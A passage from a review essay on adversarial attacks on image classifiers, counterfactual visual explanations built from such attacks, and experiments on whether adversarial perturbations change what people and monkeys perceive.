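| Method | Confidence | ℓ2 distance | LPIPS | FID | Realistic | Meaningful | Subtle |
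|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 0.932 | 48 | 0.35 | 17.6 | 34.7% | 62.0% | 45.0% |
| ℓ1.5 attack | 0.945 | 26 | 0.20 | 25.6 | 24.6% | 48.4% | 50.6% |
| Blended Diffusion | 0.825 | 108 | 0.58 | 27.9 | 52.2% | 38.7% | 31.0% |

DVCE has the best FID and the most meaningful changes, but it alters the photograph more than the direct attack does. Blended Diffusion has the worst FID, yet participants most often called its images realistic. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues explain that people judged whether a picture looked real regardless of whether it showed the target class. Blended Diffusion often replaced the photograph with an unrelated one, which can look real without being a useful explanation.

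### Filtering the attack through a diffusion model

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, needed no robust network. Their method, ACE, attacks the classifier through a filter F that adds a little noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model:

$$\underset{x'}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; L(F(x'), y') + \lambda_d\, d(x', x)$$

Here y′ is the target class and d is an ℓ1 or ℓ2 distance. The attack runs PGD for 50 steps without a fixed perturbation budget, and each step follows the gradient back through the filter to the pixels. Fine speckle doesn't help the attack because the filter removes it before the classifier receives the image. On CelebA faces, the filter used only 5 of the 50 noise steps in the diffusion process to preserve the structure of the photograph.

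The filter can still alter irrelevant details, such as the hair when only the smile should change. A second stage therefore marks the regions that changed most and regenerates the picture. At every denoising step, it replaces everything outside those regions with the original photograph plus matching noise, so the final image matches the original there.

Jeanneret and colleagues used several automatic measures to compare ACE with DiME, their earlier method, which steers a diffusion model towards the target class.

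- The flip rate is the share of images for which the classifier gives the target answer.
- sFID is a version of FID that compares the altered pictures with a separate half of the originals. Ordinary FID compares them with the photographs they came from, and so rewards untouched pixels.
- Similarity compares the codes that another network gives to the original and the altered image, with 1 for identical codes. A face-recognition network supplies the codes for faces, and a general image network does so for traffic scenes.
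- COUT runs from −1 to 1. It is high if the classifier's probability moves quickly from the old class to the new one as the changed pixels replace the originals.
- For faces, a further network counts how many attributes, such as glasses or a beard, differ between the two pictures.

The results below are for the ℓ1 version of ACE. BDD100k is a set of traffic scenes, and the classifier labels each one as calling for driving forward or slowing down.

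| Test | Method | FID | sFID | Similarity | COUT | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | DiME | 3.17 | 4.89 | 0.729 | 0.526 | 3.72 |
| CelebA, smile | ACE | 1.27 | 3.97 | 0.874 | 0.783 | 2.94 |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 | 0.673 | 0.650 | 2.63 |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | ACE | 3.21 | 20.2 | 0.894 | 0.550 | 1.56 |
| BDD100k | DiME | 7.94 | 11.40 | 0.946 | 0.244 | – |
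| BDD100k | ACE | 1.02 | 6.25 | 0.997 | 0.745 | – |

Much of ACE's advantage in FID comes from copying most of the original photograph. On CelebA-HQ, its FID is less than a fifth of DiME's, but its sFID is almost three quarters of DiME's. ACE's flip rate was at least 95% on faces and traffic scenes.

ImageNet was much harder. Jeanneret and colleagues tested three pairs of similar classes. The ℓ1 version flipped the classifier's prediction for 47% of images between zebra and sorrel (a brown horse), 77% between cheetah and cougar, and 85% between Egyptian and Persian cat. The ℓ2 version flipped 81%, 95% and 97%. The researchers attribute the difficulty to the classifier's use of context. A zebra's surroundings may contribute to the "zebra" prediction, and an edit confined to the animal doesn't change them.

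Strictly speaking, ACE explains the classifier and the diffusion filter together, and one of the paper's tests shows that this matters a little. For smiles, 99.97% of the attacked images kept the target answer after passing through the diffusion model with the coarse steps used in the attack, but 93.37% did with the full set of finer steps. A few of the changes therefore worked only with the filter used in the attack.

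### Searching inside a generator

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, moved the attack out of pixel space altogether. Their method first finds a short list of numbers z from which a generator G can rebuild the photograph. It then repeats the step

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \nabla_z f(G(z))$$

until the classifier's score f for the target reaches a chosen level. Here η is the step size. Every intermediate picture comes from the generator, so the changes should always look like natural variations. There is no penalty on distance to tune, but nothing besides the early stop keeps the result close to the original either.

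On handwritten digits, the attack turned a 4 into a 9 by curling its left prong. It also lengthened the top-left stroke of a 6 that the network had misclassified as a 0, until the network classified it correctly. On CelebA faces, Goldwasser and Hooker trained separate predictors for labelled attributes and reported how much each prediction changed. Averaged over 100 images, the features most associated with "young" included makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows.

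They didn't compare the method with a wide range of others, since their aim was ease of use. They also describe two failures. The generator sometimes rebuilt a face with different eyes or hair before the attack began. In another case, the attack shortened a person's hair to change the predicted gender, but the attribute scores didn't reflect this because the dataset has no label for hair length.

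A generator can also introduce changes that don't affect the classifier's output, like the dog's muzzle and ears that appeared along with the texture. On celebrity faces, a step that adds wrinkles might also remove lipstick.

### Holding spurious features fixed

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, tried to remove such unwanted changes. They noticed that ACE sometimes put dark patches on women's chins when making them look older, and attributed this to a correlation in the data between age and beards among men.

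CECAS splits the classifier's internal features into a part that causes the label and a "spurious" part that merely accompanies it, assuming that the two are independent. A small extra classifier learns to predict the label from the spurious part. The attack then minimises the usual loss on the filtered image plus a penalty for changing the extra classifier's output. A second stage restores the unmarked regions, as in ACE.

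Qiao and colleagues report flip rates of 90.00%, 93.33% and 83.33% on the three ImageNet pairs, compared with 76.67%, 76.67% and 80.00% in their own runs of ACE. All six figures are multiples of 1/30, so each pair may have had as few as 30 test images, in which case the last difference is a single image. They report an FID of 4.2 for ACE on CelebA smiles, while Jeanneret and colleagues reported 1.27 for the same task, so scores from the two papers can't be compared directly.

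They also had GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, rate the pictures from 1 to 10. CECAS came first on seven of eight datasets. They told GPT-4o to consider, among other things, whether the changed regions were causally relevant, which is what CECAS is designed to achieve.

A more basic problem with CECAS is that its explanations can leave out features the classifier uses. Qiao and colleagues accept that the classifier may rely on spurious features, but hold them fixed because changing them seldom gives useful advice. For a traffic sign, they call the shape spurious, in contrast to what is on the sign. But if the classifier decides by shape, the shape causes the prediction even though it doesn't cause the correct label. A counterfactual that keeps the shape fixed then hides the fault an engineer would most want to find. Likewise, the dark patches on women's chins could correctly show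 that the classifier treats dark chins as a sign of age. The flip rate fell as Qiao and colleagues raised the penalty, which we would expect if the classifier used some of the features the penalty protects.

### How much of the picture comes from the helper

Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, object that DVCE's robust helper network may obscure the classifier's part in the counterfactual. People use counterfactuals to judge what the classifier has learned, so an explanation that is plausible but not faithful can mislead them. This risk applies to any method in which another model generates the image.

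ECED avoids the robust network. A heat map from the explained classifier determines which region may change, and the attack sets its gradient to zero everywhere else. The masked gradient still points within 90° of the full one, so a small step along it still helps the attack. However, the image generator also receives the name of the target class as text, so given the words "Persian cat", it can draw long, fluffy fur without any help from the classifier. DVCE is less exposed to this problem because its diffusion model learned from images without class labels, so class features can come only from the explained classifier and the robust network.

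There is good reason to use a generator, because it confines the search to something like the possible worlds that Wachter and colleagues wanted, while the classifier's gradient still selects the change within that space. But the generator also limits which changes are available, and the finished image doesn't show which of them were needed to change the classifier's output.

Boreiko and colleagues avoided the problem by using only the classifier, which then has to be robust. ACE still uses the helper, but its filter uses little noise and its second stage restores the unmarked regions. One can test the remaining features by changing them one at a time and checking the classifier's response, or by running the same helper with a different classifier and seeing whether the pictures change.

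Jeanneret and colleagues carried out the first kind of check with real photographs. Their counterfactual images suggested that a face classifier treated frowning as a sign of age and high cheekbones as a sign of smiling. When they photographed one person before and after frowning, the prediction changed from young to old. The classifier also labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red makeup on the cheeks raised its confidence. No generator had altered these photographs, so the classifier itself was relying on these clues. The check covered only a couple of clues and very few people.

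Boreiko and colleagues also used their attacks to show that an ImageNet classifier associated the class "granny smith", a green apple, with watermarks. They traced this to a bias in the training photographs and found the same association in other ImageNet classifiers.

These discoveries show that the pictures can reveal a false clue, but not how often they miss one. Measuring that would require a classifier trained with a planted clue, such as a coloured square added to every training photograph of one class. Researchers would then know what the explanation should show and could count how often each method showed it.

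### Automatic scores and people's ratings

Most of the numbers above come from automatic measures, which may not capture what people want from an explanation. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested such measures on tabular data. They used one method to generate 85 counterfactuals for three tasks: deciding whether a mushroom is edible, estimating a person's obesity level and predicting heart disease. Each of 167 participants rated 12 counterfactuals for apparent accuracy, clarity, plausibility, level of detail and satisfaction, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. The five ratings agreed closely enough for the researchers to average them into one quality score.

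They compared the ratings with seven automatic measures. Four measure how many variables changed, how far they moved, how close the result is to real data, and how unrelated the changed variables are to one another. The other three measure the joint confidence of two classifiers in the new class, how much closer the result is to that class than to any other (the "trust score"), and the share of the model's most important variables that changed.

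Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score, at 0.307, which explains about 9% of the variance. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value. The overall correlations were weak partly because the tasks had opposite patterns. For mushrooms, several measures of the size and spread of the change correlated negatively with the ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, the trust score and two other measures correlated positively, between 0.37 and 0.52. For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

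Liedeker and colleagues interpret the mushroom result as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, which is correct only if higher numbers mean better ratings. The questionnaire ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. The correlations are weak either way, but the preference they indicate depends on the direction of the scale.

Combining measures didn't help either. Models were trained to predict the ratings from each of the 127 possible combinations of the seven measures. Linear regression and even the best type of model, the random forest, did worse on average than always guessing the mean rating. In the most favourable example described, the best combination explained 33% of the variance in satisfaction with the heart disease explanations.

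Some of this weakness comes from the data. Participants agreed little with each other, and a measure can't closely match noisy ratings. With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per task, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. It also used a single generation method, which limits how much the explanations differ. Automatic scores might still separate a very good method from a very bad one.

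The study doesn't directly test FID, COUT or similarity between images. The two small image studies give mixed evidence on FID. Its ranking of the three norms of Boreiko and colleagues matched people's judgements of realism, but it placed Blended Diffusion last where people placed it first. A small lead on these scores, such as CECAS's over ACE on CelebA, is therefore weak evidence of a better explanation.

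Participants in the two image studies rated how the pictures looked, and those in the tabular study rated how good the explanations seemed. None of them had to use an explanation to predict what the classifier would do with a new input, so a helper that drew a convincing but irrelevant change could have received high ratings.

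## Whether adversarial changes alter what people see

Linsley and colleagues expected that attacks on the features people rely on would mislead people as well as networks, but they didn't show anyone the attacked images. Other researchers have been showing people such images since 2018. Nearly all of them made people choose from a fixed list of answers, so each result has to be compared with the score that guessing would give.

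### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random high-contrast patterns that interrupted further processing of the image. Participants pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" and "dog", so guessing would be right half the time. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 32 levels out of 255, eight times the usual ImageNet limit. The researchers computed them against ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also blurred the outer parts of each image before giving it to the networks, to imitate the eye's blurrier peripheral vision.

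Any noise can make a briefly seen picture harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. This keeps its size and texture but removes nearly all its effect on networks. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the attacked images than with this control. The same was true of 16 of 24 people for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. In a further test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane that an attack of up to 40 levels had pushed towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the attack's target significantly more than half the time in all three groups, so the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to recognise.

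*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by a team that included Elsayed, reports an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants. Error rates were 4 to 9 percentage points higher for attacked images than for the upside-down control. When 50 other people could look at the cats and dogs for as long as they liked, they still got 13.5% of attacked images wrong, compared with 8.9% of control images. Part of the effect may therefore come from perturbations covering informative parts of the animal that the upside-down perturbations leave clear.

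### Guessing a network's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a network had labeled pictures. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. The eight experiments ran online, most with 200 people, and each picture stayed on screen until the participant answered. In the first, people picked the network's label over the label of another pattern 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the other experiments, between 81% and 91% of participants beat chance.

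Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed how little agreement with a network it takes to beat chance. In one experiment, people chose among 48 labels for each of 48 patterns. Anyone who chose the network's label for at least two patterns counted as agreeing with it, and so did half of those who matched it once. By that rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. They recalculated agreement in every experiment as the average share of pictures on which a participant matched the network.

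| Pictures | Choice | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | network's label or another pattern's | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns | network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns | 48 labels, guess the network's | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | one of eight images to fit a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | nine digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
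| Photographs with a small altered corner | two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with altered textures, from three angles | two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement is above chance in every row, but none of the 335 people who faced 48 labels matched the network on even half the patterns. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colour or outline to rule out unlikely labels, so they tested ten of the patterns with four labels each. When the three wrong labels were random, people matched the network 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared a visible feature with the pattern, the figure fell to 28.5%, against 25% for guessing. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, for example, the wrong labels were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The researchers picked these labels to be confusing, so the test was harsh, but the network had chosen "volcano"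 from 1,000 labels with over 99% confidence. People did no better than chance on images that the researchers generated themselves by attacking random noise.

Zhou and Firestone accept that people probably couldn't decipher tiny changes spread over a whole photograph, which is what most attacks produce. They also distinguish between looking *like* something and looking *to be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. An image network's output can't reflect this difference because the network must always pick a label, and their participants had no way to express it either.

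### Tiny changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues tested attacks of 2 to 16 levels and let people look for as long as they wanted. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph and chose which looked more like a cat, for example. In the most careful of these experiments, the photograph showed neither a cat nor a truck, and attacks had pushed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The same pair also appeared with the question of which looked more like a truck. People's choices shifted with the question, so they can't have been simply picking the sharper or less distorted picture.

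With changes of at most 2 levels, people chose the version that the attack predicted 52% of the time. A network not used to compute the attacks chose it 85.3% of the time. If people and the network guessed whenever the perturbation did not influence them, it determined about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's. Averaged over all four perturbation sizes, people's choices were 5 to 7 percentage points above chance. The effect is small but reliable, since the experiment had 389 participants and two other experiments with different controls gave similar results.

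People still classified the photographs correctly when asked directly, with few errors even at 16 levels. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, a Google DeepMind post on the study, say that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. People's visual systems therefore pick up something in these perturbations, but the perturbations don't work as explanations, because a person who looks at an omelette and is told that the network answered "cat" learns nothing about why.

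One result complicates the use of ClickMe maps as a measure of relevance. Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of attacked images, one computed on a transformer and the other on an equally accurate convolutional network, and asked which looked more like the target. People clearly tended to choose the transformer's image, whose perturbation contained more edges. But Linsley and colleagues had found that attacks on transformers fall further from the regions people mark as informative. The two studies used different networks, but an attack could miss those regions and still make the image look slightly more like the target.

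### Faces altered towards another species

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, tried to change the category of images completely by making human faces look like monkey faces, monkey faces look human, and noise look like a human face. People saw each picture for 1.5 seconds and had unlimited time to answer. The average change per colour value ranged from 14 levels, which the researchers considered barely perceptible, to 28.

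Attacks computed on 14 ordinary networks together had essentially no effect on people, even at the largest size, or on face-selective neurons recorded in two monkeys. This suggests that brief viewing was important to the result of Elsayed and colleagues. Other methods worked, including blending a face towards a real face of the other species and using an image generator trained on both species.

To decide whether a picture had changed category for the monkeys, the researchers trained a classifier on the neurons' responses to unaltered faces. When they used the generator to make the largest changes to human faces, the classifier labeled 21% of them as monkey faces. The figure was 16% when they applied the same changes upside down, perhaps because those changes still contain pieces of a monkey's face.

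### Robust networks as guides

The largest effect on people comes from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They recruited 119 people online and showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no mask afterwards. Participants then had unlimited time to choose which of nine labels best described it: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. Random guessing would be correct about 11% of the time. Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle. The researchers used mistakes on these trials to estimate how often each person answered at random, and corrected the results for it.

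They computed the changes with PGD on four versions of ResNet50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph, they made one untargeted attack away from its category and eight targeted attacks, one towards each other category, at sizes up to 50.

Untargeted attacks of size 30 on the network trained at a budget of 3 led people to abandon the original category about 90% of the time. Attacks of the same size on the ordinary network changed people's answers very little. However, a person who couldn't make out the picture and pressed a button at random would also miss the original category eight times out of nine, or 89% of the time. The 90% figure therefore shows that people could no longer recognize the original category, but not that they saw another animal.

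The targeted attacks give evidence that adversarial changes can alter what people see. With changes of size 30, people chose the intended category 60% of the time, although the original category was always among the options. Attacks on the ordinary network had no such effect, and neither did blending the photograph towards a random picture of the target category within the same budget. Attacks on the network trained at a budget of 3 needed a change of about 9 to move 10% of answers to the target, and attacks on the one trained at 10 needed about 11. Attacks on the network trained at 1 were much less effective, so a moderate amount of robust training worked best, as it had for gradients.

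The effect didn't depend on the particular photographs. When the starting pictures showed the same animals but came from another source, 51% of answers moved to the target. With assorted pictures from the internet and social media, 55% did. Attacks could also steer people towards nine animal categories for which the network had no trained classifier, though less reliably. Other attacks combined features of two categories in one picture, and people's answers were often split between the two. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to the untargeted result.

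Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a second robust network, trained in the same way from a different random start. This comparison is fairer than one with the attacked network, because the attack had no access to the second network's weights or to people's brains. Changes typically had to be about twice as large to shift people's answers as much as the second network's.

### From attack to counterfactual

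Suppose an attack of size 10 makes the second robust network classify a photograph of a dog as a frog. If the twofold difference holds for this photograph, most people will still answer "dog" at size 10 and will answer "frog" only at about size 20. The picture is therefore an adversarial example at size 10. Raising the budget to about 20, with no other change, lets a person see the frog features and understand the network's answer, so the picture can serve as a counterfactual for people.

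The smallest change that flips the network lies at the lower end of that range, where people still see a dog. In Freiesleben's terms, that change is the counterfactual, and the picture that people can understand is only a contrastive explanation, with about twice as much change as was needed to flip the network. Making an attack understandable to people therefore loses some precision about the change needed, even when the network is robust. A series of pictures at increasing perturbation budgets would show viewers both the point where the network flips and the point where people can understand the change.

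For the ordinary network, raising the budget to 30 didn't change how people read the picture. An attack's size is therefore not enough to make it relevant to people, because it also has to move the image in a direction that means something to them. Adversarial training supplies such directions. The prediction of Linsley and colleagues holds only partly. The smallest attacks that fooled their adversarially trained ResNet50 may have averaged about 5.4 on the scale from 0 to 1. If so, they were below 9, the size needed to move even a tenth of people's answers to the target, and would probably still deceive.

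### Whether a change of 30 is small

Gaziv and colleagues call their perturbations "low-norm" and the results "wormholes", meaning short routes from one perceived category to another. They limited the perturbations to an ℓ2 norm of 30 because random noise of that size doesn't change people's answers, and because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. To make the experiments comparable, the table lists each perturbation's equivalent ℓ2 norm on an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

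| Change | Levels per colour value, out of 255 | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest | up to 2 | up to 3 |
| Usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet | up to 4 | up to 6 |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, largest | up to 16 | up to 24 |
| Gaziv and colleagues, main results | 20 on average | 30 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 14 to 28 on average | 22 to 43 |
| Elsayed and colleagues, main test | up to 32 | up to 49 |
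| Two typical ImageNet photographs | 85 on average | 130 |

A change of 30 is ten times the largest change that the best guide network was trained to withstand. Concentrated in one spot, it can redraw a small animal's face. It is small compared with the distance between two photographs, but much of that distance comes from differences in background, lighting and the animal's position.

The comparison with random noise is also weak. Noise spreads over all of the image's 150,528 dimensions, so noise of size 30 typically moves the image only about 0.08 along any one of them, whereas an attack can move it the full 30 in a single direction. People ignore random noise of this size, but that is almost no evidence of how they will respond to a targeted change.

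"Low-norm" therefore accurately describes distance, but it is misleading if readers take it to mean hard to notice. If a change alters what people see, it is also less clear that they are being fooled. Elsayed and colleagues could say that their participants had made a mistake because people with unlimited time still saw the original animal. They noted that anyone who wanted to fool people without a time limit would need a better source of true labels than people's answers. If most people who look at an altered photograph of a dog for 800 milliseconds see a frog, it's hard to say in what sense the right answer is still "dog". Similarly, if an artist painted a frog over the dog and left most of the photograph alone, nobody would say that viewers who saw a frog had made an error.

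### A changed percept or a guess

The distinction between resembling a frog and appearing to be one also matters here, because participants had to choose the category that "best" described the picture and couldn't answer that it was a dog with odd markings or no animal at all. As few as two people may have judged each picture, so the percentages describe large sets of pictures better than any single one.

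When the attacks started from random noise instead of photographs, 70% of answers matched the target, the highest rate of all. Yet Gaziv and colleagues report that for some categories the method often failed to produce convincing pictures from noise. Noise contains no competing animal, so people may choose "crab" as the best available answer even if the picture only faintly resembles one. Some choices in the main experiment could also have been based on a faint resemblance.

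Guessing can't explain why people picked the intended category out of nine 60% of the time, and this result is far larger than the 52% that Veerabadran and colleagues found when people felt they were choosing at random. Most likely, many of the altered photographs did look like the new animal to people, while others only looked more like it than like the alternatives. Asking people to name what they saw without a list, or to rate their confidence, would distinguish these cases.

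### Steering neurons in monkeys

Tests on neurons don't depend on a list of answers. Researchers fit a network to recordings from a monkey's brain, use it to compute images that should drive particular neurons, and check whether the neurons respond as predicted. Prince, Livingstone and Konkle (2025) used this method to compare an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust one, with recordings from inferotemporal cortex. The two networks predicted responses to natural images about equally well. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* describes the same kind of comparison and reports dramatic differences in how well the two networks could control the neurons. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) cites a wider evaluation by Prince and others, which found that predicting neurons well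 doesn't ensure control over them. Deliberately altered images can therefore reveal differences between networks that don't show up in their accuracy on ordinary photographs.

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used a robust ResNet-50 to steer activity at groups of about ten recording sites in three macaques. On the first day, they recorded responses to more than 10,000 photographs, then fitted the network to those responses overnight. They then altered new photographs with PGD to raise the activity of chosen sites while leaving the others unchanged. On the second day, they showed the monkeys both versions, for 100 milliseconds each in most experiments.

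Activity moved in the intended direction by an average of 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the unintended change. Four standard deviations cover roughly the whole normal range of a site's responses. The network predicted larger and cleaner effects than the monkeys showed. Similarly, robust networks were easier to sway than people in the 2023 experiment.

The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals to the researchers, who didn't test what the monkeys or people perceived. The researchers suggest that many patterns of activity in this part of the brain may correspond to nearly the same perception. If so, an image can strongly change the activity of a monkey's neurons without changing what the monkey sees, and recordings of neurons can't replace asking people what they see in a picture.

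## Whether robustness shows that a network has learned human features

Large perturbations computed on robust networks can change what people see in an image, while perturbations of the same size computed on an ordinary network barely change it. One possible reason is that robust networks have learned the features people use. If so, a network's robust accuracy would also measure how human-like it is.

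1. Networks are easy to fool because they use predictive patterns that people can't see.
2. Robust training removes those patterns.
3. What remains is what people use.
4. Robustness therefore measures how human-like a network's features are.

### Three meanings of "feature"

The argument depends on the word "feature", which has three meanings in this literature. In work on adversarial examples, it often means any input pattern that helps predict the label. In research on the inner workings of networks, it means a direction in a layer's activity, where moving along that direction makes the feature stronger. In ordinary speech, it means something people can name, such as a muzzle or a wheel.

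A faint texture can predict "dog" even though nobody could name the texture. Browne and Swift mention a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and its direction matches no single thing people have a word for.

The argument moves from predictive patterns to features that people use, so it needs evidence that people rely on the patterns left after robust training. The classifier that associated "horse" with blue sky is a counterexample, because people can name blue sky but don't use it to recognise horses. Robust training left this pattern in place because it is large and visible, and small changes can't reverse it.

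### Predictive patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. They scale f to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data, and label the two classes y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker makes the worst change δ that the budget Δ allows:

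$$\mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Suppose one pixel is always 0.01 brighter in photographs of dogs than in photographs of cats. After scaling, the feature f is 1 for every dog and −1 for every cat, so it predicts the label perfectly. An attacker who can change the pixel by 0.02 can move f by 4, turning a dog's 1 into −3. The feature is therefore useful but not robust, and neither property is defined in terms of human perception.

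To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues added a small targeted perturbation to each CIFAR-10 training image so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen class. They then relabelled the image with that class. For example, a photograph of a cat might carry invisible noise and the label "dog". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. They repeated the experiment with the simplified ImageNet.

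| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the best evidence. If every cat was labelled "dog" in training, the visible animal predicted the label perfectly, so a network that had learned to recognise the visible animal would classify every cat in the test set as a dog and score close to zero. The new network reached 43.7%, so on many photographs the patterns it had learned from the noise outweighed the visible animal.

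With random target classes, the attacks might leave visible traces of those classes. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, which found that such traces could account for a small amount of the accuracy. The traces don't explain the last row well, because the visible content there points to the wrong class.

The experiment also helps explain why an attack on one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled images. The better an architecture learned from them, the more often attacks on the original network also fooled a normally trained network with that architecture.

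However, invisible predictive patterns don't explain every attack. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and don't teach a new network to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights.

### Whether the patterns are useful beyond classification

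Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a pattern should count as truly useful only if it helps under several ways of learning. They compared ordinary training on labels with three methods that learn without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar codes to altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise.

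They built one version of CIFAR-10 from the features of a robust network and another from those of an ordinary network. They then trained networks on each version with all four methods and fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned. Their score is the classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the same method trained on the original images, using the lowest ratio among the four methods. The robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust features 0.307.

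Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker plants in training images to make the network associate it with a label. They also found that attacks transferred well between three architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when those networks shared an architecture.

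The poor transfer is evidence that the invisible patterns a network uses depend on how it learned. The usefulness scores are weaker evidence against Ilyas and colleagues. In the non-robust images, the visible content comes from an unrelated photograph and only a faint pattern matches the label. A network trained to fill in missing patches is unlikely to learn that pattern, because it contributes almost nothing to the picture. But the first step of the argument requires only that the pattern can predict the label and that a classifier trained on labels can use it, and both can still be true.

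### Features packed too closely together

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain attacks by how a network stores its features, meaning directions in a layer's activity. A layer with 512 units has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent many more features than that if only a few occur in any one image. Researchers call this superposition. The directions then overlap, so the presence of one feature makes others appear slightly present.

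Suppose 100 other features each overlap with the direction for whiskers by 0.1. An attacker who activates each of them by 0.1 raises the whisker signal by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as real whiskers might. The change to the image would mix 100 unrelated features, so it could easily look like noise.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped where features shared a direction in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, features overlapped about half as much on average in the adversarially trained network as in the ordinary one.

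Researchers can't directly measure or alter superposition in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure for ResNet18. They trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of active features. The reconstruction errors were smaller for adversarially trained networks. PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

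They write that they know of no other explanation for the smaller errors. But robust networks may ignore fine detail, which would make their activity vary in fewer ways and be easier to rebuild, even if their features overlap as much as before.

Their account must also explain why new networks learn real classes from the mislabelled images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. But a new network with a different architecture could benefit only if it arranged its features in a similar way, which their experiments don't establish.

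If attacks work mainly because of superposition, a network's vulnerability to invisible noise isn't evidence that it uses invisible patterns. The network could represent whiskers and muzzles much as people do and still be easy to fool because those features overlap with many others. Robust training might then only spread the same features further apart. Gorton and Lewis can't say how much superposition contributes in real networks, and the same network may be vulnerable both because of superposition and because it uses invisible patterns.

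### What robust training removes

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to build a dataset containing only the patterns that a robust network uses. For each training photograph, they took an unrelated photograph, altered it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the training photograph, and gave it the training photograph's label. Patterns that the robust network ignores should stay close to their values in the unrelated photograph, which have nothing to do with the label.

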